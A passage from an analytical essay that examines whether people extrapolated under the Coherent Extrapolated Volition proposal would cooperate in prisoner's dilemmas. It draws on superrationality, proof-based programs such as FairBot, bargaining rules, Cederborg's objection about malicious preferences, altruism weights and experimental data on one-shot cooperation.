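Spread, the unpredictability of an extrapolated wish, can make people less alike, depending on its source. Suppose the AI gives each person a 50 percent chance of becoming superrational. If the AI is uncertain only about which argument is stronger, and everyone would respond to the stronger one, then either everyone becomes superrational or nobody does. If the outcome instead depends on each person's mood or on the order in which they hear the arguments, about half of them will become superrational. Each person's volition is equally spread in both cases, but a superrational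 player would find everyone else like her only in the first.

### A population of mixed reasoners

Suppose that 40 percent of extrapolated people are superrational, and that nobody can tell who they are. A superrational player expects the others of her type to do whatever she does, while the remaining 60 percent behave the same way regardless. Her average payoffs depend on how those people behave:

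| What the other 60 percent do | She cooperates | She defects | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Cooperate half the time | 2.1 | 2.2 | Defect |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3.4 | Defect |

These results match the mirroring thresholds derived earlier, which are one third when everyone else defects and one half when everyone else cooperates.

When the others always defect, the superrational players cooperate and average 1.2, while the defectors average 2.6. When the others always cooperate, the superrational players defect and average 3.4, while the cooperators average 1.8. The population then averages 2.44, although everyone would get 3 if the superrational players cooperated too. A minority of superrational people could therefore make an otherwise kind population less cooperative.

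If the superrational player could recognize other superrational players, she would cooperate with them and defect against everyone else. Her average payoff would rise to 1.8 among defectors and 4.2 among cooperators.

Superrational cooperation requires less similarity between people when a single act benefits many others. In the game with the postal worker, cooperating costs you $5. Suppose you haven't heard any prediction, and your cooperating raises the probability that each of the other nineteen players cooperates by *d*. You then expect to gain 19 × $2 × *d*, so cooperating is worthwhile if *d* is above 5/38, or about 13 percent. With a million other players, a tiny *d* would be enough. Oesterheld relies on such large numbers when he argues for cooperating with distant civilizations. But he thinks the conditions for superrational cooperation are usually absent among people on Earth, because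 they have other evidence about how their neighbors behave. Extrapolated people would presumably have even more such evidence.

### Wolf's dilemma and reverberant doubt

Even people who are alike may doubt that they are. Bob Wolf, the logician who defended defecting in Hofstadter's game, invented a dilemma that depends on this doubt. Twenty people from your high school class sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000. If anyone does, those who pushed get $100 each and the rest get nothing.

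Hofstadter thought it obvious that he should not push. Wolf said he would push without hesitation, even if the others were all logicians.

Holding back is better if you think there is more than a one in ten chance that all nineteen others will hold back. If they decide independently, this requires each of them to be about 89 percent likely to hold back, so pushing is better if you think each person has even a 12 percent chance of pushing.

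Hofstadter describes how a much smaller doubt could grow. You start out sure that everyone should hold back. Then it occurs to you that one of the twenty might waver, and this makes you waver slightly. But if you are wavering, the others probably are too. Now it seems likely that somebody will push, so you had better push as well, and everyone else has probably reached the same conclusion. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt". He thinks quick reasoners would be more vulnerable to it than "amiable slowpokes", because they see the danger sooner. If so, thinking faster could make extrapolated people less able to rely on each other.

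The same thing could happen in the mixed population. Suppose 40 percent are superrational and the rest always defect. If seven out of every forty superrational players lost confidence and defected, the remaining cooperators would make up 33 percent of the population, just under the one third they need, so they should defect as well.

In Wolf's dilemma, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, someone who is sure that the others will hold back does best by holding back too, so reassurance is enough to solve it, even for causal reasoners. In the prisoner's dilemma, a causal reasoner who is sure that the other player will cooperate gets 5 by defecting. Players there need to know both what the other is likely to do and how that choice depends on their own.

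### Programs that look for proofs

The computer programs in Howard's model can read each other's code, and they cooperate only with copies of themselves. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call such a program CliqueBot and point out that it defects against programs that work the same way but have different code. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does. But if the opponent does this too, each simulation has to contain another one, and neither program finishes.

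LaVictoire and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if one exists, and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It is less clear what two FairBots do when they meet. Mutual cooperation seems consistent with their rule, but so does mutual defection, since neither could then prove that the other cooperates. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles the question. It concerns formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then the statement is true", it can prove the statement itself. The argument then goes as follows:

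1. If there is a proof that one FairBot cooperates, the other cooperates, because that is its rule.
2. A proof that both cooperate would supply a proof that each of them does. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do.
3. The system can prove everything in steps 1 and 2, since they follow from the programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates.

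The reasoning behind step 4 uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Suppose L has a proof. Then the system can also prove that L has a proof, and by combining this with L it can prove that both programs cooperate. By step 2, they do cooperate. So if L has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is L itself, so we have proved L, and therefore both programs cooperate.

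Vladimir Slepnev first showed that two FairBots cooperate. They do so even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different axioms. A practical version that searches only for proofs up to some length also works if the limit is high enough.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second test it needs slightly stronger axioms, because it must be able to prove that another program's search for a proof will fail. With the standard payoffs, the three programs earn:

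| Program | Against a copy of itself | Against FairBot | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

No program can get more than 3 against PrudentBot, because PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. So if you had to submit a program to play against PrudentBot, you could not do better than to submit PrudentBot. This is true even if you follow CDT, because your opponent's move depends on what it reads in your program. Visibility can therefore support cooperation without superrationality, but only if the players act on conditional rules like PrudentBot's. If two people could see that they both follow the dominance argument, they would still both defect.

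### Whether people modeled by one AI could see one another

The AI in Yudkowsky's proposal has a model of everyone, and the extrapolated people in Arbital's description know whatever the AI knows. Taken literally, this would make them completely transparent to each other.

Extrapolated people might not be fully visible to one another. The AI's predictions may be spread over several possibilities, and FairBot would not cooperate on a 70 percent forecast that you would, because it requires proof. People who could read each other only imperfectly would be closer to Gauthier's constrained maximizers, who have to be at least twice as likely to recognize each other as to be fooled. LaVictoire and colleagues treat full access to an opponent's code as a limiting case that would be unusual even between artificial agents. Human beings also may not have a rule for the dilemma that anyone could read.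 Someone as undecided as Martin Gardner was about Hofstadter's game might puzzle even a person who could see all his thoughts.

How much extrapolated people could see of one another would also depend on the AI's designers and on what people want. Yudkowsky wants people to be extrapolated as they wish to be, and many would not want their minds open to everyone.

Whether extrapolated people cooperate also depends on what they can see of one another. The postal worker reveals what the other players have chosen, which removes an evidential decision theory (EDT) player's reason to cooperate. FairBot reads its opponent's decision rule and can tell from it whether the opponent's cooperation depends on its own. An AI trying to help extrapolated people cooperate would do better to show them how the others decide than what the others will do.

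### Unequal players and many possible bargains

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the two players can cooperate in only one way, and both gain equally from it. Billions of extrapolated people would differ in what they want and what they have to offer, and could cooperate in many ways.

Some bargains are ruled out if the players reason alike. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who adopts the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". This can't work, because the reasons that lead him to it would lead a player called Dana to make an exception for Dana. But reasoning alike doesn't determine a single bargain when players are in different positions.

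Oesterheld shows this with three people who reason alike and can send each other cake. Player 1 has one strawberry cake and one vanilla cake, and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Player 2 has three vanilla cakes but likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. Player 3 has one strawberry cake and likes both flavors equally. Count one unit for a cake of each player's less preferred flavor, and one unit for any cake of player 3's. Oesterheld suggests a division that is better for everyone than keeping what they have, but it is easy to find others:

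| | Each keeps their own | Oesterheld's division | Another division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3 | 5 (one strawberry, two vanilla) | 4 (two vanilla) |
| Player 2 | 3 | 4 (one strawberry) | 8 (two strawberry) |
| Player 3 | 1 | 2 (two vanilla) | 2 (two vanilla) |

Player 1 prefers Oesterheld's division and player 2 prefers the other. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same doesn't settle which division to use, because the players have different cakes to give.

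Oesterheld proposes that everyone maximize the same weighted sum of all the players' utilities, with weights that don't favor the person doing the calculation. To see why, suppose each of two people can either take 10 units for themselves or give the other 11. If each counts their own interests as worth 20 percent more than the other's, both will take the 10, because 10 × 1.2 is more than 11. With equal weights, both would give, and each would get 11. Treutlein proves more generally that, under certain mathematical conditions, if players maximize different weighted sums, some other outcome would be better for at least one of them and worse for none.

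The weights still have to be chosen, and utilities alone don't determine how much each person should count, because you can multiply all of someone's utilities by 100 without changing what they prefer. One method Oesterheld considers is to rescale everyone's utilities so that they vary by the same amount across the possible outcomes. Treutlein objects that this can leave a player worse off than with no compromise. In Treutlein's example, the first player can give up 1 unit to provide the second with 3, but the second can do nothing useful in return. Their utilities already vary equally, so maximizing the weighted sum requires the first player to give up the unit. The first player can expect only to lose from this compromise and so has no self-interested reason to join it.

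Treutlein prefers John Nash's bargaining solution, which chooses the agreement with the highest product of the players' gains over what they would each get without an agreement. For the cakes, this product is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 under Oesterheld's division and 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 under the other, so Nash's rule favors the other division. Treutlein suggests that players who can't communicate might all arrive at this rule because it follows from a few plausible principles.

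They might, but similarity alone doesn't require it. Treutlein uses Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which each player does as well as they can expect to, given what their own choice indicates about everyone else's. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one example, and so is every outcome that is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium. Both ways of dividing the cakes therefore qualify.

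Nash's rule also depends on what would happen without an agreement. Each player might pursue their own goals, or threaten to do something worse to get a better deal. Treutlein shows that bargaining from threats can produce a worse result than a Nash equilibrium. Smaller groups may also do better by making their own agreement without the rest. When cooperation between two players harms a third, there is sometimes no agreement that is better for everyone than acting separately and also gives no group a reason to break away.

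Extrapolated people might have an advantage over Treutlein's players, who live in separate universes and can only guess at each other's reasoning. If extrapolated people grew up together, they could negotiate, though they would still need a rule for what happens if negotiations fail.

### Gaining power by wanting to harm others

In one version of CEV, each extrapolated person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain as if one person chosen at random would decide everything if they failed to agree. Yudkowsky adapted this from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament for ethical theories, meant for someone who is unsure which theory is right.

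Thomas Cederborg showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this gives extra power to people who want to hurt others. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to Arbital's entry on CEV in 2023. He imagines that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good.

Suppose Heaven is worth 1 to an ordinary person, Hell is worth −100 and an empty future is worth 0. With a random dictator, there is a 99 percent chance of Heaven and a 1 percent chance of Hell, for an average of 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. An empty future is better, so the 99 percent who would create Heaven would let the 1 percent who would create Hell have all the resources in the universe in return for not creating it.

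This agreement is better for everyone than the random dictator, just as both players getting 3 is better than both getting 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Extrapolated people who reasoned and cooperated perfectly could therefore agree to it. Yudkowsky concluded that negotiations should not start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably notice this problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

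A commenter on Cederborg's post replied that true fanatics are rare, and guessed that nobody would still want to torture others forever after reflecting on it. Rarity helps, but if one person in a million wanted to create Hell, and value rose in proportion to resources, everyone else would still give up about 0.01 percent of the future to remove the risk. That is about a hundred times the fanatics' share of the population. The claim about reflection is an empirical guess, and Cederborg answers that the procedure would still give the most power to whoever was most lastingly determined to hurt others.

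Another commenter objects that Cederborg's original example relies on unlimited amounts of suffering, and that human preferences are not unbounded. In the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg responds with a milder case, in which Steve wants everyone else to be punished but will settle for extra resources instead, and gets more of them the more hateful he is.

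The obvious fixes also have problems. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers allowing only actions that make nobody worse off. Among billions of people, anything a powerful AI did, including doing nothing, would make somebody worse off, so this rule would allow no action. Replacing the random dictator with majority rule would let a united 51 percent hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible, even if the majority barely cared about doing so.

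Rescaling everyone's utilities to vary equally, the method Treutlein rejected, has a different flaw. Cederborg imagines Bob, who wants exactly one outcome and considers all others equally worthless. Bob's utilities hardly vary across the enormous number of possible outcomes, so the rescaling magnifies his one preference enough to outweigh the preferences of billions of ordinary people.

Cederborg thinks each person should have real influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. One suggestion is to count a preference about a person, say Steve, only if it shows concern for his well-being or he would approve of counting it. This would prevent people from gaining power through open malice. But a preference for punishing Steve might still count if the person who held it sincerely believed that punishment would be good for him, so the designers would have to decide what qualifies as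 concern for someone's well-being.

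## Cooperation that comes from changed values instead of changed reasoning

Cederborg's examples are about people whose extrapolated selves would want to hurt others. If extrapolation made people kinder instead, they might cooperate without reasoning in any new way. Premise 4, that their preferences still form a prisoner's dilemma, could then be false, which would leave no dilemma for superrationality to solve.

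### Payoffs and preferences

A paper in *ISSA Proceedings 2010* (2010) defines the prisoner's dilemma by how each player ranks the four outcomes, so dollar amounts alone can't show whether two people face one. Testing premise 4 requires asking how extrapolated people would rank the outcomes, all things considered.

A commenter on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* who teaches game theory writes that most textbooks and lecturers correctly explain that the payoffs include everything the players care about, but that students mostly misunderstand this anyway. Yudkowsky blames the usual stories about prison sentences. He thinks that with these stories, telling students to count everything they care about is about as ineffective as telling a jury to ignore hindsight.

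Some of what people care about is hard to put in a payoff table. Dennett, for example, cooperated in Hofstadter's game because he would feel better about the money. Nozick called this kind of value "symbolic utility" and argued, in a passage that Pacuit quotes in *Rationality (Lecture 14)*, that an act's meaning depends on the alternatives and their payoffs. Cooperating expresses that you are a cooperative person only if you had something to gain by defecting. Any bonus added to the table to represent this value would therefore depend on the other payoffs, so it could not be a fixed amount.

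### How much people would have to care

A simpler kind of concern is easier to model. Suppose each player adds *a* times the other player's payoff to their own. If *a* is 0, they are selfish, and if it is 1, they care about the other player as much as themselves. The standard payoffs are then worth this much to you:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 + 3*a* | 5*a* |
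| You defect | 5 | 1 + *a* |

If the other player defects, cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 and raises theirs by 4, so it is better when *a* is above 1/4. If the other player cooperates, cooperating lowers your payoff by 2 and raises theirs by 3, so it is better when *a* is above 2/3.

| Weight on the other's payoff (*a*) | If the other cooperates, you get | If the other defects, you get | Best act |
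|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 by cooperating, 5 by defecting | 0.5 by cooperating, 1.1 by defecting | Defect |
| 0.5 | 4.5 by cooperating, 5 by defecting | 2.5 by cooperating, 1.5 by defecting | The opposite of the other's |
| 0.8 | 5.4 by cooperating, 5 by defecting | 4 by cooperating, 1.8 by defecting | Cooperate |

Below 1/4, defecting still dominates and premise 4 holds, even though the players care about each other. Above 2/3, cooperating dominates, so a causal reasoner cooperates regardless of how the other player thinks.

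When each player's concern for the other is between 1/4 and 2/3, the players are in a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and each wants to swerve only if the other won't. Suppose extrapolation raises Fred's concern for strangers from 0.1 to 0.5. He is now willing to cooperate with someone he expects to defect, because a small loss to him is a large gain to them. But he would still defect against someone he was sure would cooperate.

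When two people each give the other's payoff a weight *a* of 0.5, each does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. If they reason causally and can't coordinate, the only equilibrium in which they behave alike has each cooperating with probability (4*a* − 1)/(1 + *a*), which is 2/3. They then average about 2.56 each in the original payoffs. Superrational players with the same concern for each other would cooperate for certain and get 3 each. In this range, premise 4 is false, but superrationality still makes a difference. It becomes unnecessary only when *a* is above 2/3.

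Altruists in large groups also have a reason to cooperate more when others cooperate too little. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) considers groups that do best when only some people cooperate. Voting can be like this, because after a certain point an extra vote isn't worth the time and effort of casting it. Suppose the best overall rate of cooperation is 60 percent, but half the group cooperates only 30 percent of the time. By Hammond's formula, altruists in the other half should cooperate 90 percent of the time.

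The more the players care about each other, the less similar they must be for evidential reasoning to favor cooperating. If the other player matches your move with probability *q*, cooperating is better when *q* is above 5(1 − *a*)/(7 − 3*a*). Selfish players need about 71 percent, as before, but players with a weight of *a* = 0.2 need only 62.5 percent. These players still face a prisoner's dilemma, and if they cooperated at 65 percent, they would do so because of both their values and their reasoning.

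Whether people face a dilemma also depends on the stakes. A commenter on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* works backward from the preferences that make a dilemma to the payoffs that would produce them. If two people each care half as much about the other as about themselves, they are back in a prisoner's dilemma when a lone defector gains 10 and a lone cooperator loses 5, with the other payoffs still at 3 and 1. Only players who give both payoffs equal weight avoid the dilemma whatever the stakes, because they both rank the outcomes in the same order. Extrapolation could therefore make people kind enough to escape dilemmas with low stakes but not those with high stakes.

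### Fairness and assurance

People can care about fairness as well as about how much others get. Many wouldn't mind defecting against a defector but would hate to exploit a cooperator. Suppose this feeling lowers a lone defector's payoff from 5 to 2 and nothing else changes. You then do best by matching the other player's choice, and cooperating is the better bet if you think they are more than 50 percent likely to cooperate.

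Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, introduced a game of this kind in a 1967 paper about how much a society should save. He called it the assurance problem, because the players would all cooperate if they could be sure that everyone else would. Mutual cooperation is now a Nash equilibrium, but so is mutual defection. Two fair-minded people who don't trust each other can therefore both defect and get 1 each.

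Impartial concern for everyone's payoffs can also produce an assurance problem. The paper in *ISSA Proceedings 2010* distinguishes "productive" dilemmas, in which mutual defection is collectively the worst outcome, from "destructive" ones, in which the collectively worst outcome is for only one player to defect. The standard payoffs make a productive dilemma, since the players get 2 in total if both defect and 5 if only one does. If a lone cooperator lost 5 instead of getting nothing, that total of 5 would fall to 0, and the dilemma would be destructive. A player who gave the other's payoff a weight of 1, equal to their own, would then cooperate with a cooperator but not with a defector.

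According to Hammond, a utilitarian should want to turn dilemmas into assurance problems. One way is to change people's preferences, for example by giving them a "warm glow" from cooperating. Another is evidential reasoning, which changes what they expect others to do. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking" in 1992, because people act as if they had an influence they don't believe they have. A strong enough warm glow would make premise 4 false, but quasi-magical thinking leaves the dilemma in place.

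### Wanting to have other preferences

In *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974), Sen proposed that people in a prisoner's dilemma might do better with the preferences of an assurance game. If two selfish players acted as if they had those preferences, and trusted each other to cooperate, they would get 3 each instead of 1. Peacock's *Conclusion* notes that Sen stressed they would do better by their "true" preferences, which are still selfish.

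Acting as if you had certain preferences is different from having them. If extrapolated people came to dislike exploiting others, premise 4 could be false. If they only acted as if they did, they would still prefer to be the lone defector, so the dilemma would remain. They would also face Parfit's objection to Gauthier, that a disposition can be worth having even though some of the acts it leads to are irrational.

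*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel ill, that is sympathy. If you feel no worse but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment. In Sen's example, a boy invites a second boy to choose between a large apple and a small one, and is annoyed when the second boy takes the large one. The second boy asks which one he would have taken. "The small one," he says, and the second boy replies that the first boy already has it. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing, so his annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment.

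The weight *a* can represent sympathy, because a sympathetic player benefits from the other player's gain. Commitment is harder to represent, because it can lead people to choose what they expect to be worse for them. A committed player might cooperate even though they know they would be happier with the lone defector's payoff of 5. Whether premise 4 is true of this player depends on whether "preference" refers to their welfare or to what they would choose.

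Sen suggests describing people more fully by how they rank whole sets of preferences. For example, someone who wishes they liked vegetarian food more ranks preferences they don't have above the ones they do. In the dilemma, a person might rank concern for others highest, assurance preferences next and selfish preferences last. Sen imagines a player asking which preferences they would like the other player to have, and then, for roughly Kantian reasons, adopting those preferences or acting as if they had them. This resembles Hofstadter's argument, except that the player chooses what to care about as well as what to do.

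The condition that we were "more the people we wished we were" calls for this kind of ranking. Suppose Fred defects today but wishes he were someone who would never take advantage of a stranger. His extrapolated self should have the preferences he ranks higher, and could then cooperate with a stranger he trusted while still reasoning causally. But Sen expects that such rankings will often be incomplete, and Yudkowsky says that extrapolating someone's wish to be better can increase or reduce spread. If Fred can't decide whether he would rather be generous or hard to fool, the AI may be unable to predict which he would become.

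Fred might also change his values by reasoning about them. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* quotes Sen's view that being rational includes examining your goals and values as well as your actions. An extrapolated Fred might become kinder because he found a good argument for kindness. That would still be a change in his values, because he would no longer want to be the lone defector.

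### A dilemma that kindness does not remove

Kindness helps only if the other player's payoff is worth caring about, and Yudkowsky designed the example in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* so that the payoff isn't. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. Humanity can produce the substance only by working with a machine from another dimension that wants it to make paperclips. Each side has one chance to seize more of the substance, but doing so destroys some of it. The two sides have never met and will never meet again.

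| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity defects | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Yudkowsky uses different numbers from the standard payoffs but keeps the outcomes in the same order. He specifies that the machine feels no pleasure, pain or sense of betrayal, so kindness toward it gives no reason to cooperate. Greater concern for the sick people would strengthen the reason to defect. Yet both sides do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

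When a reader said that humanity should defect, Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't said he would defect. Another reader took this to mean that he had abandoned causal decision theory, and Yudkowsky had indeed left few other reasons to cooperate.

Extrapolated people would have feelings, unlike the machine, but they might still care about things that seem worthless to one another. Oesterheld describes two distant people, one devoted to reducing suffering and the other to art. They could be completely unselfish and each still want to be the lone defector, because each would put the extra resources toward the cause they thought better. Extrapolation could therefore make people much less selfish without making premise 4 false, if they still disagreed about what is valuable.

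### The determined altruist

Yudkowsky first remarked in 2004 that a "determined altruist" can always find a way to cooperate. He was discussing the AI's programmers, whose choices would greatly affect the future whether they liked it or not. He thought they could at least avoid being jerks. He joked that if people wanted to fight over the random numbers used to start the program, he would roll thirteen dice to choose them and then auction the dice on eBay.

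He repeats the remark when discussing rival AI projects. He sets aside those that want to take over the world and those that don't worry about their own mistakes, then asks whether the rest would have anything to fight over. He says he doesn't know, but he thinks the projects could agree not to care as long as they didn't know either.

Yudkowsky expects the programmers to cooperate because they are altruists. Neither passage relies on decision theory, since he doesn't say that they would all reason alike or that one project's choice would be evidence of another's. The rival projects could also talk to each other, unlike players in separate rooms.

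With the standard payoffs, an altruist whose weight on the other player's payoff is above 2/3 cooperates no matter what the other player does. But altruism does not always favor cooperation. In the paperclip example, an altruist who cares about the sick people has a reason to defect, and that reason gets stronger the more determined she is to save them.

### If most people stay selfish

Extrapolation might also leave most people selfish. Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that perhaps only 20 percent of people are nice, or would become nice when extrapolated. The rest might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent conscious beings. No voter would be among the victims, so only the 20 percent who cared about fairness would object.

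Arbital calls this the "selfish bastards" problem. In its example, 90 percent of extrapolated people want rights for themselves but also want the freedom to create artificial people and hurt them, and they want this so much that even strong opposition from the other 10 percent can't outweigh it. Arbital's remedy is to give the project's contributors a veto, which depends on the contributors having better values.

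Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, though he called his evidence for this "worthless reasoning". He also pointed out that recoiling from an imagined horrible future is part of human psychology too, so the extrapolation should take it into account. That is a reason to expect extrapolated people to have some concern for others, but it doesn't establish whether their concern would be above 2/3, or even above 1/4.

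If most extrapolated people were selfish, premise 4 would usually be true, and they would need superrationality or something like it to cooperate. But superrationality would not make up for their lack of kindness. If the selfish 90 percent cooperated perfectly with one another, they would still gain nothing by sparing the artificial people, who would have no say in the extrapolation and nothing to offer in return. Better cooperation might even help the majority overrule everyone who objected.

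### Asking what "we" should do

Some theories of cooperation combine changes in values and reasoning, or change who makes the decision. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories of team reasoning, in which players ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" They look for the combination of moves that is best for the group, and then each does their part. In the standard dilemma, mutual cooperation is best if the group's good is the total payoff.

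The game Hi-Lo illustrates how team reasoning differs from altruism. Two players each choose High or Low. They get 3 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. It seems obvious that they should both choose High. But a player who only looks for the best response to the other's choice can conclude only that they should match it. Becoming more altruistic wouldn't help them decide, because both players already want the same outcome. Team reasoners can choose High because they see that both choosing it is best for them as a group.

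Team reasoning therefore changes the decision-maker from the individual to the group. It also requires the players to judge outcomes by what is good for the group, so it needs a way to combine the members' preferences. Bacharach thought people begin to reason this way when they identify with a group. Sugden emphasized that they also need confidence that the other members are reasoning as a team.

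John Roemer, an economist and political philosopher, proposed a rule closer to Hofstadter's. In his book *How We Cooperate* (2019), people who practice "Kantian optimization" choose the act they would most like everyone to choose. In the standard dilemma, this means cooperating. Roemer also applies the idea to people in unequal positions, such as fishers of different abilities who share a lake. Each fisher asks whether they would like everyone to fish, say, 10 percent longer, rather than whether they would gain by fishing longer while everyone else's hours stayed the same. They are in equilibrium when no fisher would want everyone's hours to rise or fall by the same percentage.

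Roemer leaves people's preferences as they are, even selfish ones, and changes how people use them to make decisions. His Kantian optimizers don't have to believe that their choices are evidence of what others will do. They cooperate because they feel solidarity with the others and trust them to cooperate too.

| Source of cooperation | What the player wants | How the player reasons | Who decides |
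|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism or fairness | Changes | Stays the same | The individual |
| Superrationality | Stays the same | Chooses the act that is best if all similar reasoners choose it | The individual |
| Team reasoning | Judges outcomes by the group's good | Finds the best combination of moves and does their part | The group |
| Kantian optimization | Stays the same | Chooses the act they would like everyone to choose | The individual |

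If extrapolated people became team reasoners or Kantian optimizers, each might still privately prefer to be the lone defector, so premise 4 could be true. Premise 2 would be false as stated, because it covers only superrationality and reasoning like FDT. Adding these other ways of reasoning to premise 2 could repair the argument, but one would then need to explain why extrapolation should lead people to feel solidarity or identify with a group.

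### Telling the routes apart

If two extrapolated people cooperate, we can't tell from that alone whether their values or their reasoning changed. One way to tell is to ask how each would treat three other players: someone they know has defected, an exact copy of themselves, and a stranger with opposed aims who reasons as they do. In the table, the stranger is like the paperclip machine, so altruists and fair-minded people see no reason to care about its payoff or treat it fairly.

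| Player | Known defector | Exact copy | Stranger with opposed aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and follows CDT | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Selfish and superrational | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Altruist with *a* above 2/3, follows CDT | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Has assurance preferences, follows CDT | Defects | Cooperates if confident that the copy will | Defects |
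| Team reasoner who needs assurance | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates only if they see themselves as a team |
| Kantian optimizer who needs trust | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates only if there is trust and solidarity |

An altruist cooperates with a known defector because giving up 1 lets the defector get 5 instead of 1. A selfish superrational player has no reason to do this, because the defector's choice doesn't depend on theirs. Someone who follows CDT and gives the other player's payoff a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 would cooperate with a known defector but defect against a known cooperator.

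The stranger with opposed aims is a better test of a player's reasoning than the exact copy, because kindness, fairness and superrationality can all lead someone to cooperate with a copy. The test works only if the player knows that the stranger reasons the same way. Otherwise a superrational player might defect too.

An AI with a good enough model of extrapolated Fred could apply this test by changing only what Fred believes about the other player. If he cooperated with his neighbors and with a known defector, but not with a paperclip machine that reasoned exactly as he did, his cooperation would come from kindness, and explaining it would not require premises 2 and 3.

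## What real people do in one-shot dilemmas and how far the target departs from it

Premise 5 is that real people behave differently from their extrapolated selves. Fourteen of Hofstadter's twenty friends defected and six cooperated, but they are a small and unusual sample. Psychologists and economists have since watched many thousands of people play, and found that they cooperate much more often than they would if they followed the dominance argument.

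### How often people cooperate

In 1995, David Sally combined 37 studies of the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, covering experiments from 1958 to 1992. Cooperation averaged 47 percent but ranged from 5 to 97 percent across experiments. Some experiments used repeated games or let the players talk, so the average is only a rough guide to what strangers do when they play once.

*The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used a game much closer to the standard one. A lone defector got 800 units, mutual cooperators 500 each, mutual defectors 200 each and a lone cooperator 20. Divided by 160, these payoffs are about 5, 3.1, 1.3 and 0.1. The players were anonymous, earned real money and learned nothing about anyone's choices until the end. This was one of eight games with different payoffs, and some participants played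 all eight while others played only one.

| Participants | Games each person played | Cooperation in this game | Average over the eight games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 students in Nottingham | 8 | 38% | 37% |
| 160 online workers | 8 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,609 online workers | 1 | 53% | 55% |

Individuals differed widely, which the averages don't show. Among the students, 25 percent defected in all eight games, 8 percent cooperated in all eight, and the other 67 percent did some of each.

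Cooperation rates also change over time. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years* reports that researchers testing for a decline in cooperation found a slight increase among more than 63,000 American participants between 1956 and 2017. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger increase over a shorter period, based on 254 Chinese studies from 1999 to 2019 with 29,249 participants. An extrapolation from people in 1960 would therefore have started with somewhat less cooperative people than one from people today.

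### Payoffs, talk and large prizes

The exact payoffs affect what real people do, though they would make no difference to a selfish causal reasoner as long as defecting dominates. An earlier version of *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports how 62 students played fifteen games. Three of the games differed only in the payoff for mutual defection. In all three, a lone defector got £12, mutual cooperators got £10.80 each and a lone cooperator got nothing.

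| Each player's payoff if both defect | Cooperation | Chance of matching that an evidential reasoner needs |
|---|---|---|
| £0.20 | 77% | more than 53% |
| £4.80 | 55% | more than 67% |
| £8.00 | 44% | more than 81% |

The last column applies the earlier formula for how often the other player must match your move before cooperating has the higher expected payoff. The formula is closely related to an index that Rapoport proposed in 1967 to predict how much people will cooperate. His index, *K*, is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, divided by the gap between a lone defector's payoff and a lone cooperator's. The chance of matching must be above 1/(1 + *K*). With the standard payoffs, *K* is 2/5 and the threshold is 5/7, as before.

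People therefore cooperate more in the games where evidential reasoning requires less similarity. We would expect this if they reasoned evidentially and differed in how similar they believed they were to the other player. But altruists would also cooperate more in those games. When mutual defection pays each player £0.20, cooperating with a defector costs the cooperator £0.20 and gains the other player £11.80. When mutual defection pays £8, cooperating with a defector costs £8 and gains the other player only £4.

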